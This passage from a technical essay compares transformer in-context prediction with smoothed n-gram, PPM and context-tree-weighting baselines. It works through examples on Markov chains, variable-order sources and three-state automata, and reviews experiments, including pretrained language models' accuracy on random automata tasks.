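| Head, very large weight, beginning token | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 1.95 | 0.85 |

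The head with weight 3 gives a total probability of 0.30 to `a` and `b`, which have never followed the sequence `a b`, and the back-off model gives them 0.33. The head splits this probability equally, whereas back-off favours `b` over `a` by three to one. The context before the `a` at position 12 matches the most recent token, and the context before the `b` at position 14 matches the older one.

If the prefix came from an order-2 chain with α = 1, the last row of the table would be optimal. The head with weight 3 would then have an expected log loss 0.010 above the optimum on this prediction, compared with 0.085 above for back-off. The head does well even though it has no explicit rule for unseen continuations.

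### Finite weights mix context lengths

In the example, a full match has a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. Since 3 = 1 + 2, this weight can be written as (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4. Every position gets the 1 regardless of context. Each 2 is for matching one particular token, and the 4 is for matching the pair. Over all twelve positions, these parts total 12 for no context, 16 for single tokens and 12 for pairs.

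The head's prediction is therefore a mixture of three predictions, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The general formula is

P(m) = Σ γ^|M| · K_M(m) / Σ γ^|M| · K_M, with γ = e^β − 1

K_M is the number of positions that match at every place in M, and |M| is the number of places in M. The formula resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, except that γ and the counts in the current prompt determine the mixing weights. If the full context is new, its term is zero and only the shorter matches contribute.

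A drawback of setting the mixture this way is that positions matching neither token reduce the weight on full matches. If the example prompt had 28 more earlier positions where neither token matched, the three full matches would have 27/68 of the weight instead of 27/40, even though there would be no new evidence about what follows a b. Add-α smoothing on the full context would give the same prediction with or without those positions.

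A fixed weight also can't converge on the true probabilities as the prompt grows. If five symbols are equally common and neighbouring tokens are roughly independent, a head with weight w gives full matches about (w/(w+4))² of its attention, however long the prompt is. For w = 3 that is only 18%. The weight per match has to grow with the length T, and D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate value for chains with independent rows:

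e^β ≈ 1 + |V| / ([1 + α|V|^(k+1)/(T−k−1)]^(1/k) − 1)

They choose β so that the partial matches add about α to each symbol's count on average, assuming all contexts are equally common. With five symbols, k = 2 and α = 1, the formula gives a weight per match of about 4.8 for 32 tokens, 7.7 for 64 and 85 for 1,024. For the example prefix, which has four symbols, it gives 3.5, so a weight of 3 is realistic.

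### A beginning token adds pseudo-counts

The beginning token adds the same amount to every symbol, whatever the prompt contains. Measured in full matches, each symbol gets

e^κ / (|V| · e^(kβ))

when every match has the same β. Setting κ = kβ + ln(α|V|) makes this exactly α. As β grows, the partial matches become negligible, and equation 8 becomes add-α smoothing on the full context.

In the example, a full match has a weight of 9, so α = 1 requires a beginning token with a weight of 36. The probability of c is then (19 + 9) / (40 + 36), or 0.368. This is below the add-one value of 0.429 because the partial matches still contribute. The two probabilities agree when the weight per match is very large.

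The beginning token also lets the head give nonzero probability to symbols that haven't occurred in the prompt. Without it, the head can only average tokens that are already there, so a new symbol gets zero probability at any β. A finite weight per match still gives some probability to unseen combinations of symbols that have each occurred in the prompt.

### When contexts share information

Adding the same pseudo-count to every symbol is right only when contexts are unrelated, and in natural language they aren't. MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, allowed for this in the prior of a bigram model. The next-word probabilities for every context come from one Dirichlet distribution, with an unknown mean m and an unknown strength α. Given m and α, the prediction for word i after word j is

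P(i | j) = [F(j, i) + α · m_i] / [F(j) + α]

F(j) is how often j has occurred as a context, and F(j, i) is how often i came next. The shared mean's weight, α / (F(j) + α), falls as the context becomes more common, without the tuning that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing needs.

MacKay and Peto estimate m and α by finding the values that make the corpus most probable. As in Kneser–Ney smoothing, the best m depends on how many different contexts a word has followed, not on its overall frequency. Their example is a passage that keeps repeating the phrase "you see". Both words occur 11 times, but "you" has a higher value in m because "see" follows only "you".

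The hierarchical model and a Jelinek–Mercer model were both trained on about two million words of Canadian parliamentary debates. On a test set of 243,000 tokens, the hierarchical model had a perplexity of 89.06, while Jelinek–Mercer scored between 88.47 and 89.57, depending on how many mixing weights it used. The two predicted about equally well, but the hierarchical model needed less computation and no held-out text, which would be an advantage within a single prompt.

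D'Angelo and colleagues use a hierarchical prior that centres the probabilities after "a b" on those after "b", and those after "b" on an overall distribution, with a strength of 5 at both levels. If the probabilities after "b" were known, the prediction after "a b" in the example prefix would be (count + 5 × probability after "b") / (3 + 5).

They have to be estimated. Applying the same formula at the shorter level, starting from the overall symbol frequencies, gives rough values of 0.463 for c, 0.219 for d, 0.193 for a and 0.124 for b. The exact calculation would give repeated continuations less influence at the shorter level, for the reason shown in the "you see" example.

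A head can come close to this if it weights the two tokens differently. With a weight of 4 for matching the recent token and 2 for matching the older one, equation 8 gives probabilities of 0.459 for c, 0.216 for d, 0.189 for a and 0.135 for b. The recent token should get the larger weight because contexts that share it also share a parent distribution.

### What the experiments found

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these ideas on order-2 chains with five symbols, using either independent rows (α = 1) or the hierarchical prior. They compared three kinds of network:

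- the construction, with nearly all its weights fixed in advance and only the β values set by the formula or learned
- a disentangled transformer with the same structure, in which training could change the weights
- a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and learned embeddings

The researchers trained the networks for a million steps on the final prediction of each sequence and measured the KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities to the predicted ones.

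With independent rows and no beginning token, the construction with β = 100 behaved like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. When β followed the formula, the construction's predictions were close to Bayes-optimal, and trained networks did similarly well. With a beginning token, even the construction with β = 100 was close to optimal, as were the trained networks.

When the rows are independent, partial matches carry no information about the full context. They are still useful without a beginning token, because averaging over many unrelated contexts gives something like equal pseudo-counts. Once a beginning token supplied these pseudo-counts directly, the trained networks attended almost entirely to it and to the full matches.

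On the hierarchical chains, by contrast, the networks kept attending to partial matches even with a beginning token, and they learned a larger β for the recent token than for the older one. D'Angelo and colleagues ran this test at nine sequence lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens. All three kinds of network performed about equally and clearly beat add-α smoothing with any fixed α. Because training adjusted only β₁ and β₂ in the construction, its comparable performance is strong evidence that soft matching is enough for this task. The attention patterns are consistent with this, since the trained networks copied tokens from one and two places back in the first layer and matched contexts in the second.

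According to the paper's abstract, trained transformers "match or outperform classical count-based baselines", but the baselines were limited. On independent rows, the networks beat raw counts and approached add-one smoothing, which is optimal there. On hierarchical chains, they beat only add-α smoothing, which ignores shorter contexts. The comparison did not include Jelinek–Mercer, Witten–Bell, Katz or Kneser–Ney, all of which use the shorter contexts that the hierarchical prior makes informative. Any of them might have matched the networks. The Bayes-optimal prediction has no simple formula under this prior, so it is also unclear how far the networks are from the optimum.

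Outperforming raw counts is even less meaningful. Every symbol can follow every context in these chains, so raw counts have infinite KL divergence whenever a continuation has not been observed. Any finite score for them depends on how the program handles zeros.

### Whether large weights give Katz back-off

D'Angelo and colleagues describe their estimator as a relaxation of Katz back-off and say that the two become equivalent as β goes to infinity. This is true for unseen contexts but not for unseen continuations.

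If the context is new and there is no beginning token, there are no full matches, so with a very large β nearly all the attention goes to the best partial matches. The head therefore backs off without any explicit rule. But if the context has occurred even once, the full matches get all the attention in the limit of large β, and any symbol that hasn't followed the context gets zero probability. In the example, the limiting probabilities are 2/3 for c and 1/3 for d, the same as the raw trigram frequencies.

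Katz's method would reserve some probability for those symbols and divide it among them according to the shorter context. The large-weight limit applies one level of matching to all the symbols and reserves no probability, so it is closer to a model that uses the longest available match without smoothing.

A beginning token with a suitable weight would create a reserve in this limit, but it would divide the reserve equally. The head needs finite weights to create a reserve and divide it according to the shorter context.

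Even for unseen contexts, the limit may use different evidence from Katz back-off. The first ten tokens of the example end in c c, a pair that has not appeared before. In those tokens, c has been followed once by a and once by c, so simple back-off gives each a probability of 1/2. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the head also counts the b at position 5, because the token two places before it is c, and gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each. The head backs off to the most recent token only if β₁ is larger than β₂ and the gap between them also grows in the limit.

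For contexts of three or more tokens, even unequal weights can't reproduce the usual order of back-off. If every β is positive, a position that matches only the most recent and third most recent tokens scores higher than one that matches only the most recent, but an n-gram model treats both as bigram matches.

The encoding of the context also affects how a head smooths. In the construction by Ekbote and colleagues, the context "a b" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "a a", 0.6 with "b a" and 0.1 with "c b". Among inexact matches, a head with slightly soft attention would therefore give the most weight to contexts that share the older token, then to the same tokens in reverse order, and then to contexts that share only the recent token. Both constructions give raw counts in the limit of hard attention, but with softer attention they smooth in almost opposite ways. A proof that a transformer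 can count n-grams therefore doesn't establish which smoothed n-gram model it will resemble.

### Selecting which earlier tokens matter

Some networks beat an n-gram model for reasons that have little to do with smoothing. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses generated sequences in which each token depends on a single earlier token at a fixed distance, or lag. The lag varies between sequences, while the transition probabilities stay the same.

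One proposed circuit for this task has three layers. The first layer looks at each token in the prefix and computes how well each lag explains it, using transition probabilities stored in the weights. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.2 under lag 2, the two lags get scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The second layer averages these scores over the prefix. The third uses the averages to select which earlier token to copy, and the stored probabilities turn that token into a prediction. Trained three-layer networks performed as well as this construction and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only networks couldn't solve the task.

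An n-gram model with a long enough context can also represent these sequences, but it uses the data inefficiently. With five symbols and a lag of 3, a 4-gram model spreads its counts over 125 contexts when only five cases matter. A network that beats it uses structure that better smoothing of the 4-gram counts could only partly recover. Some of the network's advantage also comes from stored transition probabilities, which no in-context counter has.

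*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends the task to sequences in which several lags matter to different degrees. A three-layer transformer can start with equal weights for all the lags, score each lag in the same way over the prefix, and shift weight towards those that explain the prefix best. This is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to weights that must add up to one. Trained networks behaved consistently with this step, and deeper networks did about as well as several steps. Equation 8, by contrast, has fixed β values, so it can give one lag more weight than another but can't adjust those weights for each prompt.

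### Choosing a baseline

A neural model that beats raw n-gram counts may do so only because it smooths them better. This effect can be large, as in the example, where the continuation has an infinite log loss under raw counts but a loss of only 1.90 under the soft head, although both use the same prefix and the same two-token context. A neural model's advantage over an n-gram baseline is worth explaining only if the baseline is well smoothed.

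Add-α smoothing is enough for Markov chains with independent rows, but for sources with related contexts, including ordinary text, the baseline should also use shorter contexts. MacKay and Peto's formula is a simple way to do this because it needs only one strength parameter per level if each shorter-context prediction serves as the mean for the next longer context. Kneser–Ney is another good candidate because Chen and Goodman found that it did best on n-grams with small counts, and nearly all the counts in a prompt are small.

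Equation 8 could also serve as a baseline. It has only k + 1 parameters, which an experimenter can tune on other prompts of the same length from the same source. Tuning them would be fair to the neural model, because its training also adjusts its smoothing to the source. If the model beats Kneser–Ney but only equals equation 8, its advantage may come from matches that skip a token, which is still a form of counting. If it beats both, it may be selecting lags, tracking hidden states or using knowledge stored in its weights.

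Equation 8 may be a less complete baseline for ordinary text. The symbols in the Markov experiments are interchangeable, and D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, under idealised training from a symmetric start, this restricts the matching head to testing whether two tokens are identical. Words are not interchangeable, so a head trained on text could treat "dog" and "puppy" as a partial match. A model with such heads could beat every exact-match counter while doing little more than a weighted count of what followed similar contexts.

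## Sources whose memory length varies

The Markov chains so far have had a fixed order, so one value of n suits every position in the prompt. Natural language has no such fixed order. In English spelling, for example, the letter after q is nearly always u, whereas the letter after e depends on the letters before the e. In a variable-order Markov source, the number of past tokens that matter likewise depends on which tokens they are.

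Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, represent such a source as a tree. A predictor starts at the root, follows the branch for the most recent token, then the branch for the token before that, and stops at a leaf, which holds the next-token probabilities. Here is a small tree with three leaves:

| Most recent tokens | Next is a | Next is b |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
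| a a | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b a | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the last token is b, the next token depends on nothing earlier, but if it is a, the predictor also needs the token before that a. A bigram model merges the last two rows, which are equally common in this source, so its prediction after a converges to 1/2 for each token. It does no better than uniform guessing in any context, and its log loss is 0.693 nats, compared with a source entropy of only 0.509 nats.

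A trigram model converges to the right probabilities but wastes data, because it keeps separate counts for `a b` and `b b`. Suppose `b b` has occurred twice and was followed by `a` both times. Back-off with a discount of 0.5 then assigns `a` probability 0.75, even if `a b` has occurred many times and been followed by each symbol about equally often. Back-off shortens a context only when data is missing, so it keeps the extra token here even though that token is irrelevant.

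The waste grows quickly with depth. Kontoyiannis and colleagues give an example with three symbols and a memory of up to five tokens. Its tree has 13 leaves and needs 26 parameters, while a full order-5 chain needs 486. In a prompt of 1,536 tokens, each of a 6-gram model's 243 contexts would occur about six times on average, and each of the 13 leaves about 118 times.

### Prediction by partial matching

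Two methods from data compression handle varying context lengths using only the prefix. A predictor with low log loss also compresses well, because a program can store a symbol of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2004) describes and compares both methods.

Prediction by partial matching, or PPM, starts with the longest allowed context. If the candidate symbol has followed that context before, PPM uses its share of the counts. Otherwise it multiplies by an escape probability, which it holds back for unseen continuations, and tries the next shorter context. Versions of PPM differ mainly in how they set the escape probability. In the common version called method C, with c(h) observations of context h and u(h) different continuations,

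P(w | h) = c(hw) / (c(h) + u(h)) if w has followed h

P(escape | h) = u(h) / (c(h) + u(h))

Witten–Bell smoothing gives this same probability to shorter contexts, but PPM passes it only to symbols that haven't followed h. An older version, method A, sets the escape probability to 1 / (c(h) + 1).

In the 14-token prefix a b c a b d a b c c b a a b, c has followed the context a b twice and d once. Method C gives c 2/5, d 1/5 and the escape 2/5. At the shorter context b, the counts are one for a, two for c and one for d, so a gets 1/7 and the next escape gets 3/7. Multiplying these out would give a total below 1, because the shorter context reserves shares for c and d, which already have probabilities from the longer one. PPM corrects this with exclusion, which removes such symbols from the shorter context's total. In the version that Begleiter and colleagues work through, the total drops from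 7 to 4, so a gets 1/4 of the escape probability and b, the only symbol left, gets 3/4. The final prediction is c 0.4, d 0.2, a 0.1 and b 0.3.

Exclusion in this form is the same normalisation that α(h) performs in Algorithm 1. PPM is therefore a back-off model with a particular rule for the reserve, and it has the same weakness on variable-order sources. Once every combination of D + 1 tokens has occurred, where D is the maximum context length, PPM predicts from the longest context alone. Some later variants use other rules to choose the context. PPM* has no maximum context length and gives priority to contexts that have had only one continuation, and PPM-Z estimates the best context length for each symbol.

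### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, or CTW, averages over all the trees up to a maximum depth D, and gives more weight to trees that have predicted the prefix well. It was originally a method for two symbols. In each context it uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which is add-α smoothing with α = 1/2:

P(a) = (count of a + ½) / (total + 1)

Write K(s) for the probability that this estimator would have given, one symbol at a time, to all the symbols that followed context s. CTW then computes a weighted probability W(s) for each context, starting with the longest:

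W(s) = ½ K(s) + ½ W(as) · W(bs) if s is shorter than D

W(s) = K(s) if s has length D

The first term stands for stopping at s and using one set of probabilities there. The second stands for splitting s into two longer contexts, one with an a before it and one with a b. At the root, where s is empty, W is the probability of the whole prefix. The predicted probability of a candidate next symbol is the root value of W with that symbol appended to the prefix, divided by the root value without it.

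For the prefix a b a b a b b a with D = 1, the first token serves only as context, which leaves seven observations.

| Context | Then a | Then b | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 5/2048 |
| a | 0 | 3 | 5/16 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 5/128 |

In context a, the three symbols that occurred had predicted probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, so the value for this context is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16. Splitting the root gives the seven symbols a probability of 5/16 × 5/128 = 25/2048, five times the probability from stopping. The average of the two probabilities is W = 15/2048, and splitting contributes 5/6 of it.

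Without context, the estimator gives b probability (4 + ½)/8, or 0.563. After a, it gives b probability (3 + ½)/4, or 0.875. CTW averages the two using these weights, so its next prediction gives b probability 1/6 × 0.563 + 5/6 × 0.875 = 0.823.

Sometimes the evidence favors neither stopping nor splitting. For the prefix b a b b a a b a, the add-one example for Markov chains, both come to exactly 5/2048, so CTW weights them equally and predicts b with probability 0.531. A predictor that assumes an order-1 chain, with the same α of 1/2, would give b probability 0.625. It would ignore the four transitions out of b, which CTW uses as evidence about whether context matters.

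With D = 1 there are only two trees, so CTW chooses between order 0 and order 1. With a larger D, it can stop on one branch and keep splitting on another. For two symbols, there are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5, but the recursion never lists them. Kontoyiannis and colleagues show that the computation grows only linearly with D and with the length of the sequence.

### The sense in which CTW is optimal

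CTW is the Bayes-optimal predictor for sources generated as follows. Starting at the root, the generator stops at each node with probability 1/2 and otherwise splits it, until it reaches depth D. It then draws the probabilities at each leaf independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2. If the first D tokens carry no information about the source, no predictor has a lower expected log loss over these sources. The same holds for other stopping probabilities and Dirichlet parameters if CTW uses the matching values.

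For other priors CTW loses this guarantee, but a weaker one applies to any single tree of depth up to D. The average includes every tree, so W is at least the tree's prior weight times the probability the tree assigns to the prefix. CTW's total log loss therefore exceeds the best tree's by at most log₂(1/weight) bits, when both use the KT estimator at the leaves. With D = 5, the three-leaf tree at the start of this section has a weight of 1/32, so not knowing the tree adds at most 5 bits to the loss, or 0.01 bits per token over a 500-token prompt. Kontoyiannis (2022) also proves in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* that the predictions converge to the true probabilities as the sequence grows.

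CTW treats two contexts as identical or unrelated, whereas the hierarchical prior that D'Angelo and colleagues use also allows them to be merely similar.

Large alphabets are a bigger practical problem. Extending the KT estimator directly to many symbols gives poor smoothing. Volf's "decomposed" CTW arranges the alphabet as a binary tree and predicts each symbol through a series of two-way choices, with a separate CTW predictor for each choice. In Begleiter and colleagues' worked example, the first choice is between a and all the other symbols.

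### Text, music and proteins

Begleiter and colleagues tested six predictors on 18 files from the Calgary Corpus (mostly English text, with some program code and binary files), 285 music sequences and several thousand proteins. They trained each predictor and chose its settings, such as the maximum context length, using only the first half of a sequence, then had it predict the second half without updating its counts. The table gives the average log loss in bits per symbol.

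| Predictor | Text | Music | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed CTW | 3.02 | 1.21 | 4.56 |
| PPM, method C | 3.03 | 1.30 | 4.48 |
| CTW on a binary encoding | 3.34 | 1.49 | 4.86 |
| Improved Lempel–Ziv | 3.20 | 1.56 | 4.88 |
| Probabilistic suffix tree | 3.52 | 1.59 | 8.09 |
| Lempel–Ziv 78 | 3.76 | 2.00 | 4.85 |

The two Lempel–Ziv methods build a dictionary of phrases. The probabilistic suffix tree selects a single set of contexts instead of averaging over many, and it did worse than decomposed CTW in all three domains, though Begleiter and colleagues suspect that they chose its settings for proteins from a poor range.

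PPM and decomposed CTW score almost the same on text. CTW's theoretical advantage therefore doesn't guarantee a better score on real data, which doesn't come from CTW's prior. The way CTW handles a large alphabet mattered more, since the two versions of CTW differ by 0.32 bits.

These scores are a little pessimistic for an in-context baseline because the predictors were frozen during the second half, whereas an in-context baseline keeps updating its counts. In published results on the Calgary Corpus with predictors that keep learning, decomposed CTW scores 2.14 bits and PPM with method C scores 2.48. Some of the improvement comes from differences in the files tested, and a single binary file accounts for much of the rest. PPM-II, a more elaborate PPM variant, reaches 2.04, so neither family is clearly the stronger baseline for text.

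The protein results suggest caution in using a counter as a lower bound. Guessing uniformly over the 20 amino acids gives a loss of 4.32 bits per amino acid, and all six predictors did worse. Using the amino acids' overall frequencies in a large protein database gives 4.19. The first half of a protein apparently helps little in predicting the second, because different parts often have different functions and compositions.

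Training on other proteins with the same structural fold greatly reduced the predictors' loss, to 1.92 bits for PPM and 1.94 for decomposed CTW. Simple counting can therefore use regularities in proteins, but it has to learn them from other proteins. If a neural model beat an in-context counter on this data, the most likely explanation would be knowledge stored in its weights.

### Transformers on random context trees

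In *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (2024), Zhou, Tian and Diggavi trained small transformers on sequences from random context trees. The 2026 conference version, which has a new title, extends the baseline comparison and the tests on networks of different depths.

The sources have three symbols and a memory of up to five tokens. For training, Zhou and colleagues generated 20,000 trees, drew probabilities for every leaf, produced a sequence of 5,120 tokens from each tree and cut each sequence into windows. Most windows had 512 tokens, and those for the deepest trees had 1,536. They tested the networks on 8,192 new trees, so a network had to infer both the tree and its probabilities from the window.

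Single-layer transformers failed. With two layers, the networks followed CTW closely on sources from CTW's own prior, where CTW is the best possible predictor. Further layers brought modest improvements. PPM did much worse than either. The 2026 version mainly uses Kneser–Ney smoothing with a tuned discount as its fixed-order baseline. It did somewhat better than PPM with method A but had the same problem. (The formula in the paper uses ordinary counts for the shorter contexts, so it is closer to interpolated absolute discounting than to true Kneser–Ney.)

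The gap to PPM could have two causes. The transformers have learned from training what these sources are generally like, and they may also choose context lengths better. Zhou and colleagues argue that the two causes can be told apart at the end of the window, where there is plenty of data and prior knowledge matters less. The gap persists there. Smoothing is an unlikely explanation because the two fixed-order baselines behave alike. The argument is reasonable, though a baseline with the right tree and the same smoothing would have measured the contribution of context length directly.

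Transformers could also beat CTW by a wide margin on sources outside CTW's prior, in which some symbols had zero probability at some leaves. CTW can't rule a symbol out. With three symbols and α = 1/2, it still gives a symbol a probability of 0.043 after ten observations of a context in which that symbol never appeared. A network trained on such sources can learn that the symbol is probably impossible there. The network may therefore beat CTW only because it has learned more about the leaf distributions, so beating CTW isn't evidence of a better method for using context.

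### How a transformer might weigh context lengths

Zhou and colleagues prove that CTW's prediction is a weighted average of the add-α predictions from contexts of length 0 to D. In the worked example above, the weights were 1/6 for no context and 5/6 for a one-token context. CTW is a form of interpolation, but its weights depend on how well each context length has predicted so far, including in neighbouring branches of the tree.

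Their construction for CTW needs D + 2 layers. The first layer copies the previous D tokens to each position, and the second collects the frequencies of the tokens that followed each recent context. The remaining D layers calculate the weights, one level of the tree at a time.

The weights depend on counts, but attention produces averages. The construction therefore also collects how often each token came *before* a context. In the 14-token prefix, 4 of the first 13 tokens are b, 3 of those 4 have an a before them, and c follows 2 of those 3. Multiplying 13 by these shares gives the count of a b c, which is 13 × 4/13 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2.

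Two layers can't do the whole recursion in this way, yet two-layer transformers did well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward part of the second layer learns approximate weights from the counts. To test this, they fixed the attention layers to compute the statistics and trained only the feed-forward and output layers. This hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and got worse as they removed information about counts. The differences were small, but they fit the finding that attention-only networks, which are enough for chains of fixed order, seem insufficient for these sources.

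On RegBench, by contrast, a reweighting network that received raw counts did much worse than one that received frequencies. The results are compatible because the hybrids here received both counts and frequencies. A count indicates how reliable a frequency is, which matters most when the network has to choose between context lengths.

Other experiments also found near-optimal prediction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used trees up to 24 tokens deep and sequences of 256 tokens. Its largest transformers matched CTW, and so did its largest LSTMs, although LSTMs did poorly on RegBench. Access to every earlier position is evidently not essential for sequences of this length. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on chains of several orders weigh the possible orders Bayes-optimally. That task is simpler because each sequence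 has a single order.

### Separating context length from other advantages

A neural model that beats a fixed-order n-gram model with back-off may only be choosing context lengths better. This could explain some of the transformers' lead on RegBench. In the five-state automaton from the RegBench section, the last symbol identifies the state if it is e or f, but after b the predictor needs to look further back. The n-gram baseline on RegBench always starts with its longest available match. CTW or a strong PPM variant would have been a more demanding comparison, although neither can represent every such automaton exactly.

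Transformers can have advantages over n-gram counters besides context length. Feder and Urbanke (2026) show this in *Learning Source Structure* with order-1 chains of 16 symbols. Each symbol encodes a hidden pair of values that change independently, and the assignment of pairs to symbols differs in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, an add-one bigram counter has a loss 0.124 bits above the minimum. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, at 0.134 and 0.143. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the 0.038 of a Bayesian predictor built for this type of source. One token of context is always the right amount in these chains, so context length can't explain the deeper networks' advantage. Much of it probably comes from sharing information between contexts, which the add-one counter can't do.

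Knowledge of this kind can also mislead a network. Feder and Urbanke trained other transformers on 64-symbol sources with a fixed, known pairing, then scrambled the symbols at test time. On one set of sources, the loss was still 2.31 bits above the minimum after 1,024 tokens, close to the 2.30 bits of the Bayesian predictor that makes the same mistaken assumption. A plain bigram counter doesn't assume any pairing, so it would reach a lower loss than both on a long enough sequence.

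An experimenter who built the source can test whether the neural model is better at choosing context length by grouping positions by how many past tokens matter there. If the neural model's lead over a long-context n-gram model is largest where one token is enough, and CTW has the same lead over the n-gram model at those positions, context length probably explains it. If the neural model also outperforms CTW, that remaining lead must have another explanation, such as knowledge of the leaf probabilities or structure shared between contexts.

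## Pretrained language models on random three-state automata

Most of the transformers discussed so far were trained on thousands of sources like the ones in their tests. Pretrained language models learned from ordinary text and code instead, so the prompt is their only evidence of what an unfamiliar source is like. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Kavi Gupta, Kate Sanders and Armando Solar-Lezama tested 25 pretrained models on such sources and compared them with n-gram models that use only the prompt. Every language model did worse than a 4-gram model. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do better.

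### Two tasks from the same automata

Each automaton has three states and reads the symbols a, b and c. A program picks a random next state for every combination of state and symbol, and marks each state as accepting or rejecting with equal probability. It discards automata whose states are all accepting or all rejecting, and automata with unreachable states. Every symbol is legal in every state, unlike in RegBench. The automaton accepts a string if the string leaves it in an accepting state.

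In the output task, the prompt lists 30 random symbols. After each of the first 29 comes a 1 if the automaton is then in an accepting state, and a 0 if it isn't. The model has to supply the last output. Gupta and colleagues give a shorter example with an automaton that accepts strings containing an even number of a's:

a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a

The final a is the sixth, so the answer is 1.

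In the completion task, the prompt contains 30 accepted strings of ten symbols each, then the first five symbols of a new string. The model has to complete the new string by adding one to five symbols, and any completion that the automaton accepts is correct. This task gives less direct evidence because the prompt shows only that each example ended in an accepting state, not which states the automaton passed through.

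### Voting among matches

The baselines here predict a single output, whereas the in-context n-gram model for RegBench gives every possible next token a probability. For the output task, an n-gram model finds earlier occurrences of the last n−1 tokens and predicts the output that most often followed them. If there is a tie, it uses the most recent match. If there are no matches, it drops the oldest token and tries again.

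In the example, the bigram model uses only the current input, a. The outputs after earlier a's were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so it wrongly predicts 0. The trigram model also uses the previous output, 0. The input a has followed an output of 0 twice before, and the next output was 1 both times, so the model correctly predicts 1.

The next table lists what each model uses in the full task. The last column is what the average number of earlier matches would be if all contexts were equally common.

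| Model | Context | Possible contexts | Average matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Current input | 3 | 9.7 |
| Trigram | Previous output, current input | 6 | 4.7 |
| 4-gram | Previous input and output, current input | 18 | 1.6 |
| 5-gram | The same, plus the output before those | 36 | 0.75 |
| 6-gram | The same, plus the input before that | 108 | 0.25 |

The 6-gram model must therefore back off most of the time.

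Voting needs no smoothing, but it gives no log loss or total variation distance, so it can be compared only on accuracy. It also ignores how much evidence there is, so a single five-token match overrides any number of conflicting shorter matches.

Preferring the longest match suits these automata because the same state and input always produce the same output, though it would be a bad rule for a noisy source. If the matches for a context have different outputs, that context doesn't identify the state, but a longer one might. The baseline is simple, but its rule is close to what someone would choose if they knew the source was deterministic.

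For the completion task, the n-gram model looks for the last n−1 symbols of the unfinished string in the examples, at places with one to five symbols still to come. It then copies the most common ending. The paper prints a sample prompt in which the unfinished string is caacb. The bigram model looks for b, and the endings a and ca tie with four votes each. The 5-gram model looks for aacb and finds six matches with six different endings, so it has to pick one arbitrarily. (One example in this prompt, caacbcaaab, starts with the unfinished string, which the stated sampling rule should have prevented. If the real tests included such cases, any model could have copied the answer.)

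Copying works because strings that end in the same symbols often leave the automaton in the same state. Each symbol's three transitions are random, so before the program discards any automata, there is a 78% chance that a given symbol sends at least two of the three states to the same state. After a few shared symbols, two strings that began differently have usually reached the same state.

### Scores

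Each score below is a percentage averaged over many automata, with 30 prompts per automaton. The exhaustive search tries every three-state automaton, keeps those consistent with the prompt, and takes a vote among them. This is practical because there are only 78,786 such automata, by Gupta and colleagues' count. The common-suffix baseline ignores the unfinished string and picks the ending whose length multiplied by its frequency in the examples is highest.

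| Predictor | Completion task | Output task |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 5-gram | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Trigram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Common suffix | 84.7 | – |
| Bigram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
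| Random string, or best constant output | 53.3 | 68.9 |

No language model reached even the bigram score on the completion task. The common-suffix result probably reflects worse on the models, since that baseline doesn't use the string it is completing.

The language models did better on the output task. Fourteen of them beat the trigram model, and the best, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 88.7%. Size made little difference. Llama 3 scored 87.5% with 8 billion parameters and 87.7% with 70 billion, and several small open models beat GPT-5 and Claude.

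Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the older proprietary models worse on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.9% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o from 83.7% to 67.8%, which is below the score for a constant guess. These models' immediate predictions apparently used patterns in the prompt that their written reasoning missed.

### Where a trigram model gets stuck

With three states and two outputs, one output always belongs to a single state, and the other is shared by two. Gupta and colleagues study an automaton that treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and outputs 1 when the running total is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 therefore leaves two possible states, remainder 1 and remainder 2.

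The input a never changes the output, and an input of b or c after an output of 1 always gives 0. A trigram model can learn these rules, which cover 5/9 of all cases. In the other 4/9 it can do no better than chance, so its accuracy can't exceed 78% even with unlimited data. A 4-gram model has the same limit, since the previous input doesn't help separate the two remaining states. The 5-gram model also uses the output before the last one, which identifies the state unless the previous input was a. This raises the limit to 93%.

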